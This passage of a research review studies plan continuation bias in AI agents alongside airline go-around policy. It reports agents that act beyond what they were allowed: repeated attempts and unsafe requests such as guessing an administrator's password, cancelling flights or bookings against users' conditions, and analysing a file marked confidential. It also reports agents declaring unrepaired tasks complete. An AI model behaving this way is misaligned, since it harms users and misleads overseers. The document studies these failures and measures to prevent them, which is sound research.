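For locked source code, the agent reaches $t^*$ once it has had an edit refused and has either seen who owns the files or been refused a change to their permissions. For a lost sandbox, it reaches $t^*$ after three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. The agent cannot know that limit, so a fourth or fifth attempt could still be sensible. Reaching $t^*$ does not prove that every possible repair would fail.

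Eight models attempted the tasks, once with a handoff tool and once without. The results below come from the runs without the tool. An agent could still end those runs by marking its repair as unverified.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a library that reads database queries. The source folder was read-only and belonged to the computer's administrator account, so the system refused the agent's edit. The agent checked who owned the folder and tried to change its permissions, which the system also refused. It now had enough information to conclude that someone with higher privileges needed to unlock the folder, but it tried the edit again, worked on a throwaway copy of the code and continued until the harness ended the run at step 80.

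The paper's introduction gives $t^*$, the step at which the agent had enough evidence to stop, as step 5 in this run. Its appendix gives step 13, which matches the 67 calls it reports after $t^*$. In either case, the agent used more than four fifths of its budget after $t^*$.

Agents also handled locked source code worst of the six faults that needed outside help. They marked the repair as unverified at the end of only 17.9 percent of these runs, compared with 52.8 percent when the whole disk was read-only and 74.5 percent when they lost the sandbox early. This may be because a permission setting looks more like something an agent can fix by itself.

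### What agents did after they had enough evidence

Across the six faults that needed outside help, agents reached $t^*$ in 98.6 percent of runs. On average, they reached it after 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 calls. 20.3 percent of runs ended within ten steps of $t^*$, and 34.0 percent used up the budget. Agents stopped before $t^*$ in 1.34 percent of runs, so they erred far more often by continuing too long than by stopping too early.

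The models behind these averages differ greatly. Each model's figures in the table come from 543 blocked runs, except for the second column, which gives its success rate on the same programs with no fault added.

| Model | Repaired with no fault (%) | Calls after $t^*$ | Stopped by the harness (%) | Marked repair unverified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 81.0 |
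| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 56.2 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 29.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 90.4 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 87.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0 | 21.9 | 0.6 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1 | 14.6 | 0.6 | 96.5 |

Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 account for two thirds of the runs that the harness stopped. Coding ability does not explain the pattern, because the two GPT-5.6 models, which were the best at ordinary repairs, always stopped by themselves, and the two Qwen models, which were the worst, almost always did.

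Agents that persisted did so in different ways. After losing the sandbox early, Kimi made about 71 more calls per run, and 79 percent of them exactly repeated an earlier call. Haiku made 74, but only 6 percent were exact repeats. Kimi seems to have been imitating its past actions, which could explain why some agents stick with a failed plan. Haiku mostly wrote new commands, but a reworded command can still follow the same failed approach.

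Some of the work after $t^*$ may have been useful, because an agent can often repair a program even if a package it depends on is missing. In a later experiment with different programs, Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired at least 46 out of 100 with this fault, without asking for help. But only 6 percent of the blocked runs had this fault, so it cannot account for much of the average.

A more serious objection is that the agents had no natural way to stop. They could mark a task "complete" and add that the result was unverified, but "complete" is an odd description of a task in which the agent has repaired nothing. When the researchers added a handoff tool and instructions for using it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Much of the persistence therefore depended on the options and instructions in the harness.

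Persistence helped the agents when the fault was temporary. They repaired 61.5 percent of the programs after one failed Git call and 60.0 percent after two failed sandbox calls, compared with 60.8 percent when nothing went wrong. They did much worse when the bug was already gone. Only 10.7 percent of those runs ended with the agent leaving the code unchanged and reporting that there was nothing to fix. The harness stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro in 54.9 percent of these runs, more often than when an obstacle blocked its work. Some agents never ran a check that would have shown that the bug was gone, so not all of these failures involved ignoring evidence.

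In 3.89 percent of the blocked runs, agents requested at least one unsafe action after $t^*$.

### When an agent can continue but should not

In the blocked repair tasks, the environment prevents the agent from finishing. In other tasks, the agent can complete every step, but new information makes it wrong to proceed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 matched pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change to the request, data or tools means it should decline or ask a question.

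An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. If an agent acts with probability $p$ whatever the task contains, it handles both versions correctly with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25 percent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5 percent, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. Gemini handled 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4 percent of those it should have declined, compared with 76.5 and 79.0 percent for Opus. The averages for all models were 80.6 and 59.1 percent. Agents were no better at declining tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than at declining tasks that only required a report.

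In 166 of the pairs, the agent could see the reason to decline in the request or the list of tools. The other 97 are closer to plan continuation, because the reason appears only after the agent starts using its tools. An essential tool may fail, sources may contradict each other, or a document may turn out to be confidential. The table shows the outcomes of the 1,637 runs where the agent should have declined for one of these reasons.

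| What the agent did | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked a question | 62.6 |
| Received the warning in a tool result and proceeded | 27.6 |
| Never encountered the warning | 8.6 |
| Acted before the warning could appear | 1.2 |

In 74 percent of the failures, the warning was already in the agent's history. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly noticed the warnings but did not comply with them. But a warning can appear in a result without the agent understanding it. In one task, location records in the history put a pedestrian in two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, which would require a speed of 42 kilometres per hour. None of the models the researchers examined flagged this, and the agents apparently never calculated the speed.

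In another task, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway. Both cases count as proceeding after the warning, but only GPT-5.4's clearly shows that an agent failed to act on something it knew.

The same difficulty arose when a user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless it had verified the traveller, but the verification tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and GPT-5.2 tried it twice, and both then declined to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It checked the traveller's account by another route and then cancelled, so it broke the user's condition without seeing the errors that GPT-5.5 ignored.

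Some agents took an irreversible action and then declined the task. The researchers call this post-hoc abstention and found it in 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those in which the agent should have declined. It was most common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1 and 8.6 percent of the runs that involved changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. This left the traveller without a flight, although the agent's final message could pass for a sensible refusal.

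These agents took an irreversible step before checking whether the rest of the plan made sense. The request contained the contradiction from the start, so they did not persist after learning something new. In the 97 pairs where the reason to decline appeared later, agents rarely acted before they could have seen it.

These results are limited evidence of plan continuation bias for two reasons. They come from only one attempt by each model at each task. In repeat runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 16 percent of the tasks it should have declined, and Kimi K2.5's on 37 percent, though their overall scores moved by only a few points. Every run also started with an empty history, so the agents had little past work that could make them stick to their plans.

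### Failing to find another route

An agent may abandon a failed plan and still not find one that works. This differs from over-persistence, because an agent is right to keep searching if a solution exists. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with 327 shopping-related queries and 1,665 tools. The agent could not see the whole list of tools, so it had to search for them. It had to combine at least five to answer a query, within 100 turns.

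The researchers then disabled tools on some of the routes to the answer while leaving at least one route open. GPT-5.4 answered 51.9 percent of queries correctly with no added disruption, about 30 percent when only one route was open, and 11.4 percent when only the longest route was open. Longer tasks are harder even when nothing breaks, so the last figure reflects the length of the route as well as the difficulty of changing plans. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with queries that only ever had one route, of the same length.

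When an agent searched for a disabled tool, the system offered a replacement that returned an error, returned a useless value or did a related but different job. Useless values, such as "tuna" from a tool meant to report a refund's status, did the most harm. Agents tried to use them in later calls more often than they tried to use the output of the other replacements. In these failures, the agent misses or misreads the evidence, since the tool gives no explicit sign that it has stopped working.

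The researchers also examined where failed runs went wrong with no tools disabled. In 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent found some useful information, then made a call that did not help and never made progress again. Across four models, the agent returned to useful work after such a call in only 3.0 percent of failures. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents seldom recover, but their sample of failed runs excludes agents that recovered and answered correctly, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

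In failed runs, the agent had found at least one tool that would have helped before 78.0 percent of its unhelpful calls. It usually chose a tool from its most recent searches, while the useful one was often further back in its history. Forgetting cannot fully explain this, because in 42.5 percent of cases a useful tool appeared again in recent results after the agent had gone off course.

An agent that keeps choosing newly found tools over older, better ones is not attached to its original plan, and it may change direction often without making progress. When an agent gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it to continue exploring, up to five times in a run. Most models improved by less than 5 percentage points in the disrupted tasks, so giving up too soon was not the main reason for their failures.

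### Does training for completion cause over-persistence?

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers often reward a coding model when its repair passes a set of tests. Suppose a passing repair earns 1 and any other outcome earns 0. If further work has a probability $q$ of success, continuing earns $q$ on average and stopping earns nothing, so training favours continuing however small $q$ is. If a justified handoff earned $h$, continuing would be better only when $q > h$. A model trained only on solvable tasks would also never encounter a case where handing off was right.

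A habit of trying again could explain why agents recover so well from temporary faults and so badly from permanent ones. It also fits the *AgentAbstain* results, in which models were much better at acting than at declining. When a model succeeded at the version of a task it should do, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the one it should decline.

A comparison of two DeepSeek models gives more specific support. The researchers separated a model's ability to tell the two versions apart from its general readiness to act. If $H$ is the share of tasks it declined when it should have, and $F$ the share it declined when it should have acted, these quantities are

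$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes the versions better, and a higher $c$ means that it leans more towards acting. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, $d'$ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was more inclined to act but hardly better at judging when to. Training that rewards action could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the two models.

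The large differences between models in the repair experiment are harder to explain. If developers rewarded completion in all eight models, that alone cannot explain why Haiku used up its budget in 90 percent of blocked runs and the GPT-5.6 models never did. The developers may have trained them differently, but the experiment has no data on this. Chen and colleagues also use a tendency towards completion to explain why the Qwen models declare tasks complete so readily. If the same tendency is to explain both endless effort and early stopping, the explanation needs to predict which one a given kind of training will produce.

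Instructions can also change the behaviour without retraining. In *AgentAbstain*, a strict policy in the prompt required agents to check each request and to decline or ask if a check failed. The policy raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on matched pairs from 40.1 to 62.9 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 36.9 to 58.2 percent. The score of Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1 to 51.2 percent because it declined tasks it should have done. Training may have set each model's default, but agents could also have continued because they thought the user wanted them to.

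None of these studies trained a model, so none tested the explanation directly. One way to do so would be to train two copies of the same model. One would practise only on solvable tasks and earn a reward for completing them. The other would also practise on blocked tasks and earn a reward for a justified handoff. If both then faced new obstacles in the same harness and only the first kept going too long, the reward would be the likely cause.

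The repair experiment also did not separate the effect of training from the effect of past work. At $t^*$ an agent had usually taken only seven or eight steps, so it had little past work to influence it. By step 40 its history could contain dozens of failed attempts, and each might make another more likely. Researchers could pause a run at step 40, remove the attempts made after $t^*$ and keep the evidence that the task was blocked. If the agent then stopped more often than one with the full history, the accumulated attempts would be part of the reason agents continue.

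## Go-around policy and why pilots rarely follow it

Airlines decide in advance when crews must abandon a landing, to try to stop them from pressing on. A go-around policy lists the conditions for a stable approach, sets the heights at which the crew must check them, and requires a go-around if the aircraft does not meet them. Most crews on unstable approaches land anyway. Some may be showing plan continuation bias, but others may be right to land, because going around has its own dangers.

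### How the policy works

Each airline sets its own limits. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reprints a typical list, which the Flight Safety Foundation recommended in 2000.

| Element | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flight path | On the correct path, with only small changes in heading and pitch needed to stay there |
| Speed | Between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it |
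| Descent rate | No more than 1,000 feet per minute without a special briefing |
| Configuration | Flaps and landing gear set for landing |
| Power | Appropriate for the configuration and not below the minimum for an approach |
| Preparation | All briefings and checklists complete |

The aircraft must meet every limit by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in good visibility. Pilots call these heights gates. If the approach becomes unstable below the gate, the crew must go around immediately. They can still go around until they deploy the thrust reversers after touchdown.

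One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and makes set callouts. In an example from AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the monitoring pilot calls "500 feet, unstable" and the flying pilot answers "go-around".

Fixed limits also spare a busy crew from judging whether an unstable approach will work. In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes say they think a crew that busy is poorly placed to make that judgment.

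### How often crews comply

About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in about 3 percent of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). For every 100,000 approaches, crews go around in about 120 unstable ones and continue about 3,880.

The counts depend on what airlines record as unstable. Most policies require a go-around when the aircraft breaks any one limit, but many airlines set their flight data systems to report only approaches that break more than one. The true number of crews who break the rule could therefore be higher than 3,880. However, a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis, off the record, that their crews comply almost every time.

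*Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), an August safety notice from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, reports that landings from unstable approaches are increasing. It gives no count or rate, so the rise could partly reflect more flights or better reporting. According to the notice, an adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. Most of these events are hard landings, tail strikes or touchdowns too far along the runway, not accidents in which the aircraft leaves the runway.

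Estimates of how many approach and landing accidents involve an unstable approach vary widely. The UK CAA cites 66 percent, from older Flight Safety Foundation data. *Examining Unstable Approaches*, by the airlines' trade association IATA, gives 26 percent for 2016 to 2020. Kaya's *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* cites an IATA figure of 16 percent for 2012 to 2016. A stable approach does not guarantee a safe landing. In a 16-year study of aircraft that ran off the runway while landing, 52 percent had made a stable approach.

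### What pilots and managers reported

The Foundation commissioned the Presage Group, a risk consultancy, to find out why crews ignore the policy. In an online survey, 2,340 pilots described their most recent unstable landing or go-around. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both in the previous five years to recall one or the other, so that differences in their answers would reflect the situation and not the kind of pilot. The table compares these two randomly assigned groups. Scores run from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning stronger agreement.

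| Answer | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with company policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Wind shear was present (%) | 20 | 13 |
| The crew could not see enough outside (%) | 19 | 10 |
| Runway was contaminated, for example by water (%) | 12 | 6 |

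Pilots who landed perceived much less risk, which Blajev and Curtis attribute to poorer situational awareness. But these pilots also met less wind shear, better visibility and fewer contaminated runways, so part of the difference in perceived risk may have been accurate. Pilots were randomly assigned to recall either a landing or a go-around, but this could not make the events equally dangerous. The groups also differed in ways that random assignment should rarely produce. For example, 27 percent of those recalling a go-around flew from bases in Asia, compared with 14 percent of those recalling a landing.

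The project's report concludes that pilots who continue find their company's criteria unrealistic. The survey scores offer little support for this, since both groups agreed with company policy to about the same extent. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) describes a second experiment that provides better evidence. The researchers described an imaginary approach to 1,754 of the pilots and asked how large a deviation would make them go around. At 1,000 feet, 30 to 40 percent would tolerate a deviation from the flight path beyond the usual limit, compared with only 10 percent at 500 feet. Many pilots therefore seem to accept this limit but think it should apply later in the approach.

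The pilots were more relaxed about speed. At 1,000 feet, more than 80 percent saw no need to go around when flying 10 knots above the reference speed, and nearly one in five still saw no need at 50 feet. This is weaker evidence of a conflict with policy, because the Foundation's list allowed up to 20 knots above the reference speed.

Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Blajev and Curtis state that in most crews who continued the approach, nobody made the decision to continue. This claim doesn't fit well with their own table, in which at least half of the pilots who landed reported having decided to continue. However, fewer than half reported that the crew had discussed going around.

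Pilots in both groups rated company pressure as having almost no influence on their decision. Those who landed gave more weight to their experience and the crew's competence. People often misjudge what influenced them, so these ratings don't rule out pressure.

Most of the pilots who landed described the landing as normal, yet many regretted the decision to land. Their regret suggests that some had fallen short of their own standards, though pilots may also be more likely to express regret in a survey about breaking a safety rule.

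Managers often did not know how rarely their crews complied. The researchers analysed answers from 128 airline managers. The 34 who estimated the compliance rate for the whole industry put it at 20 percent on average, about seven times the true figure. Managers who gave a rate for their own airline averaged 34 percent. Nearly all worked for companies with a flight data programme, but 37 percent disagreed that they debriefed every crew who broke the policy. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, Curtis explains that pilots who don't comply "will get no feedback one way or the other".

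Only 164 of the 880 people who visited the managers' survey completed it. If those most interested in the problem were more likely to answer, managers in general may know even less. The researchers could not check the estimates against each airline's records, so some of the high ones could be correct.

Smith and colleagues argue that when a company does not respond to landings from unstable approaches, crews may conclude that such landings are normal. They call this the "normalization of deviance". It can explain why a crew with no attachment to the original plan might still land, since a crew used to such landings may not think anything has changed.

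### The risks of going around

A crew on an unstable approach must either land or go around. By the expected-value rule, they should land if going around would be more dangerous. The UK CAA's figure of 80 to 100 doesn't show which is more dangerous, because it appears to compare unstable approaches with stable ones, and a stable approach is no longer one of the crew's options.

Most pilots get little practice at going around. Blajev and Curtis write that a short-haul pilot does it once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. To go around, pilots have to add power, raise the nose, retract the flaps and landing gear in stages, and follow a route that may be complicated. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, they also have to check that the autopilot and automatic throttle are doing the right thing.

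About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If the 3,880 crews per 100,000 approaches who now continue all went around instead, there would be 388 more potentially hazardous outcomes at that rate. The actual number might be lower, because crews may be more likely to report go-arounds that went badly, and because they would get more practice at going around.

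Full compliance with go-around policy would also be a large change for airports. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around in 0.29 percent of approaches, or about 290 in 100,000. Full compliance would add another 3,880 per 100,000, making go-arounds roughly 14 times as common.

The project also reviewed published investigations of 64 go-around events between 2000 and 2012. It classed 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate risk and 21 as carrying no risk from the go-around itself. The sample was not random, so these counts do not show how often go-arounds are risky. In 34 of the 43 high- or moderate-risk events, the risk came from how the pilots managed or flew the go-around, most often because they did not begin it effectively.

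Crews had delayed the decision to go around in 39 percent of the high-risk cases but only 8 percent of the moderate ones. Delay may therefore make going around more dangerous, so a crew that should have gone around at 1,000 feet could be right to land once it has descended to 50 feet.

Breaking the rule therefore doesn't prove bias. An aircraft approaching a long, dry runway slightly too fast is outside the limits, but landing may still be safer than going around. Blajev and Curtis leave it to future research to determine where the two risks balance.

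A strict rule may be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, because crews may be unable to tell which cases are the exceptions. The UK CAA allows a captain to continue if a specific, identifiable hazard, such as an aircraft fault or the position of other traffic, makes going around the greater risk. Schedule pressure and unease about flying a go-around do not count. According to the commentary in AIN, there are very few other legitimate reasons to continue, and deviations result from deliberate noncompliance, poor teamwork or failed leadership by the captain. This explanation omits crews who misjudged the approach.

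### A later decision height

Blajev and Curtis propose separating the stability check from the decision to go around. Their guidelines use the same three gates in all weather.

| Height | Required state | If the aircraft is not in that state |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Flaps and landing gear set | Continue only if it can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Fully stable | Continue only if it can be stable by 300 feet |
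| 300 feet and below | Fully stable | Go around without hesitation |

The first two gates still require some judgement, but crews can base it on simple arithmetic. On a normal descent path, an aircraft travels one nautical mile for every 300 feet it descends and loses about 15 knots per mile with its flaps and landing gear down. Between 1,000 and 500 feet it can therefore lose

$$15 \times \frac{500}{300} = 25 \text{ knots}.$$

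An aircraft can lose 35 knots by 300 feet. Flight 1455 was more than 50 knots too fast at 1,000 feet, so even this later gate would have required a go-around. The proposal is also stricter on speed, allowing only 10 knots above the reference speed instead of 20.

The final gate has to be high enough for the aircraft to climb away safely. In an extreme case, an aircraft descends at 1,500 feet per minute with its engines idling, and the engines take eight seconds to reach full go-around power. The aircraft loses another 200 feet in that time, so a gate at 300 feet leaves a margin of 100 feet.

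In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues tested the idea using NASA and FAA flight simulators. In the first experiment, 36 airline pilots had to land from 500, 300 or 100 feet with varying errors in speed, position and descent rate. In the second, 24 pilots did the same from 500 or 300 feet in different wind and visibility. None could go around, so the researchers could measure how well crews recovered from each height.

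Errors at a height of 500 or 300 feet made little practical difference to the landing, moving the touchdown point by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet to the side. Errors at 100 feet moved it by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet to the side. A final gate at 300 feet therefore looks about as safe as one at 500, while 100 feet is too low.

The 24 pilots from the second experiment returned for a third, in which they could choose to go around. The simulator disturbed most approaches between 500 and 300 feet, and the pilots went around in 54 percent of all runs. That rate is far higher than in real operations, but the pilots had instructions to go around if the aircraft was outside the limits at 300 feet, and they had no passengers or schedule to consider. The experiment therefore does not show that a lower gate would make airline crews comply more often. Afterwards,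 14 of the 24 pilots found the new criteria acceptable, but 40 percent were uncomfortable with deciding as low as 300 feet. Campbell and colleagues kept the 300-foot gate but added a requirement for an appropriate engine setting.

The UK CAA, however, warns that a lower gate for visual approaches may lead to more rushed, unstable approaches and leave less time to go around. The simulator experiments could not test this because each run began at or below 1,000 feet. Crews who know they have until 300 feet to stabilize might start slowing down later, and only data from ordinary flights could show whether they do.

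### Callouts, alerts and follow-up

Under many current procedures, the monitoring pilot speaks up only when something is wrong. Silence can mean that the approach is stable, that the pilot missed a problem, or that the pilot did not want to challenge the captain. Blajev and Curtis recommend a callout at every gate on every approach. If the aircraft is unstable, the monitoring pilot should repeat the warning every 50 or 100 feet until the crew fixes the problem or goes around. The flying pilot should answer "continue" rather than "landing", because "landing" suggests that the crew has already ruled out a go-around.

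An automated system can make the same calls regardless of how the captain might react. Honeywell's SmartLanding, for example, monitors speed, flap setting and the angle of approach, and announces "unstable" if the aircraft is outside the limits at low height. Blajev and Curtis think such systems could be the most effective remedy. But crews can ignore automated warnings too, as flight 1455's crew did with an automatic warning to pull up.

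Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant for stable approaches with several airline pilots in a research simulator. They found that it improved safety, especially compliance with the go-around rule. The trial was small, and pilots in a simulator may be more willing to follow advice than pilots flying a full aircraft that is running late.

Berman and Dismukes suggest that crews prepare for a change of plan before they become busy. The pilots should state the threat, how they would recognise it and their initial plan for dealing with it. They should then ask, "What if our assumptions are wrong?", and consider how they would know and whether they would know in time. For example, a crew that expects a storm to stay clear of the airport might watch for a change in wind direction, which they would have to notice while they still had enough fuel and room to divert. Berman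 and Dismukes offer these questions as advice in their Flight Safety Foundation article and report no trial of them.

The remaining proposals concern management. Airlines should set targets for compliance, tell crews the actual rate and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the pilots, so that they are willing to explain what happened. They should also promise never to penalise a crew for going around. Berman and Dismukes add that airlines should publish the criteria as firm rules rather than guidelines. Blajev and Curtis would leave some room for judgement. For instance, a company that normally requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway might let a crew agree beforehand on ten seconds when the runway is long and dry, so that the crew would not be inventing an exception under pressure.

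In 2017, the project's review committee recommended trying the new guidelines in airline operations before the Foundation adopted them. According to Campbell and colleagues, several airlines have since revised their criteria. It is unclear whether this has changed what crews do. In August 2026, AIN still put the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around at 3 to 5 percent, the range airlines had reported to the project nearly a decade earlier.

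## What helps agents abandon a failing plan

Airlines try to stop crews from continuing with a failing plan by setting limits in advance, requiring callouts and promising not to penalise go-arounds. Researchers have tried comparable measures on AI agents, mostly by changing the agents' tools or instructions. A useful trial also counts how often the measure makes agents give up too soon.

### A tool for handing off the task

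Chen and colleagues ran each task in their repair benchmark with and without a handoff tool. Calling the tool ended the run and filed a report on the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted fixes, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. The researchers instructed agents to use it for lasting environment faults that the agents could not fix.

Agents still took about 7.5 steps to reach $t^*$, the point at which they had enough evidence, so the tool did not speed up their diagnosis. But when an obstacle needed outside help, the average number of calls after $t^*$ fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and only 6.7 percent of runs still used up the budget. The share of runs with an unsafe request after $t^*$, such as guessing an administrator's password, fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. Shorter runs also leave less time for such requests, so agents may not have become more careful at each step.

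With the tool, behavior changed most in the models that had persisted most. The share of runs that the harness had to stop fell by 73.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 64.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5.6 models had always stopped by themselves, but with the tool their calls after $t^*$ fell from about 11 to between 2 and 4. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed off in only 19.7 percent of runs and mostly kept declaring tasks complete but unverified.

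The tool also led to some premature handoffs. GPT-5.6 Terra's success on temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent. In nine runs it handed off without repairing anything, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. All nine were among the 15 runs in which the editing tool failed first. Terra never handed off in the 87 runs in which a shell command failed first. Part of the drop could be chance, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell by 3.9 points even on tasks with no fault. Across all eight models, repairs after a temporary sandbox failure fell by only 1 point.

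The closest counterpart in aviation is the promise never to penalise a crew for going around, which also makes stopping an acceptable outcome. Chen and colleagues explain the tool's effect in much the same way. However, they added the tool and its instructions together, so the instructions alone might have worked.

A handoff is useful only if the recipient can act on the report. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 reports without telling it which model wrote each one. It judged 74.1 percent sufficient to act on and the rest in need of clarification. Nearly all the reports described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. The travel agent would make this mistake if it reported that the flight to Vienna was full but not that it had already bought a ticket to Frankfurt.

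Models that hand off often do not necessarily write good reports. Kimi handed off in 82.0 percent of runs, but Terra rated only 52.7 percent of Kimi's reports as sufficient, compared with 86.9 percent for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which handed off rarely. Terra rated its own reports highest, at 92.1 percent, which may partly reflect a preference for its own style. The researchers did not compare Terra's ratings with human ones. Terra saw only the task and the report, so its ratings measure how complete a report was, not whether it was true.

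### A reminder of the evidence

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the handoff tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. The monitor applies fixed rules to the agent's calls and their results. When source code is locked, it combines the refused edit, the file's ownership and the refused permission change into one message, with their step numbers, and offers a partly completed handoff report. The message prompts the agent to consider what it can still do and includes a caution that the record does not prove that every fix has failed. The agent then decides what to do next.

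The researchers tested the monitor on 102 repair tasks that they had not used to design it, with five obstacles. The agent had the handoff tool in every run. If it handed off, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued its remaining steps. With the monitor, handoffs rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent of runs and completed repairs from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. The table gives the number of runs out of 102 for each obstacle, without and then with the monitor's reminders.

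| Obstacle | Handoffs | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Source code locked against changes | 4 → 79 | 2 → 43 |
| Unreadable source code | 12 → 51 | 4 → 26 |
| Read-only disk | 2 → 14 | 0 → 7 |
| Full disk | 3 → 14 | 1 → 9 |
| Sandbox lost early | 62 → 59 | 32 → 26 |

The two file-permission faults account for 63 of the 72 additional repairs. The monitor sent no reminders about a lost sandbox, because repeated connection errors do not show whether the loss is permanent. A monitor of this kind can help only with obstacles its designers foresaw.

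On 149 tasks with no obstacle, the agent succeeded 50.3 percent of the time without the monitor and 49.0 percent with it. To show that the monitor does no harm, the researchers had decided in advance that the success rate must not fall and that the data must rule out a true fall of 3 points. The results met neither condition, since the rate fell and the data could not rule out a true fall of more than 10 points. However, the monitor never sent a reminder in these runs, so it could not have caused the difference. A monitor that sent reminders more readily might interrupt plans that were going well.

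The trial also provides little evidence about agents that persist for a long time, because Qwen3-Coder 30B almost never used up its budget even without the monitor. Its main fault was declaring completion when it should have asked for help. Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 would be a better test of whether a reminder can stop an agent that keeps going.

In a follow-up, the harness automatically retried failed calls up to twice, which made no significant difference to success. The agent had already recovered by itself from every temporary sandbox failure in that trial.

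The monitor resembles an automatic cockpit warning that an approach is unstable, but it also connects reports that arrive several minutes apart, which the Little Rock pilots had to do from memory.

### Instructions in the prompt

A simpler approach is to tell the agent when to change course. In the scheduling test where the reliable group of tools changes without warning, Ye added an instruction to reuse whatever had just worked and to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails". Set-shifting accuracy, Ye's main measure, rose sharply for two models. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the instruction, then with it.

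| Model | Set-shifting accuracy | Turns with no call to group C while it was reliable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61 → 52 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34 → 44 |

The rise in GPT-5.5's score overstates its improvement. It had already completed most requests, but by mixing groups within a turn, which lowers the score even on completed requests. The instruction also told agents not to mix groups. DeepSeek's improvement is stronger evidence that the instruction helps agents abandon a failing plan, because DeepSeek had often stayed with a group that no longer worked. In one run with the instruction, it tried all three groups in the turn after a change, found the one that worked and used only that group afterwards.

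This rule is the closest of these measures to a go-around policy, since it sets both a condition and a response before the run starts. It suits Ye's test, where a broken tool stays broken until the next change. But during a temporary fault, an agent that followed the rule would abandon a tool that might work on the next call. A developer would have to choose how many failures to allow for each tool, just as airlines choose their limits to suit a landing.

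A clearer error message did not have the same effect. When Ye replaced the bare failure signal with a statement that the tool was temporarily unavailable, neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted better. Each model had only four or five runs, and the word "temporarily" may have encouraged the agents to wait. Still, the result suggests that these agents needed a rule for responding to failures more than a better description of the failure.

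How developers describe the alternatives can also matter. In two other sets of tasks, Ye presented the tool groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers that could each do the whole job. In 53 of 64 matched comparisons, agents used fewer groups per turn when the groups were presented as rivals. Using fewer groups helped when agents settled on the reliable one. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.26 in one set of tasks, but Gemini narrowed its choice to a group that did not work.

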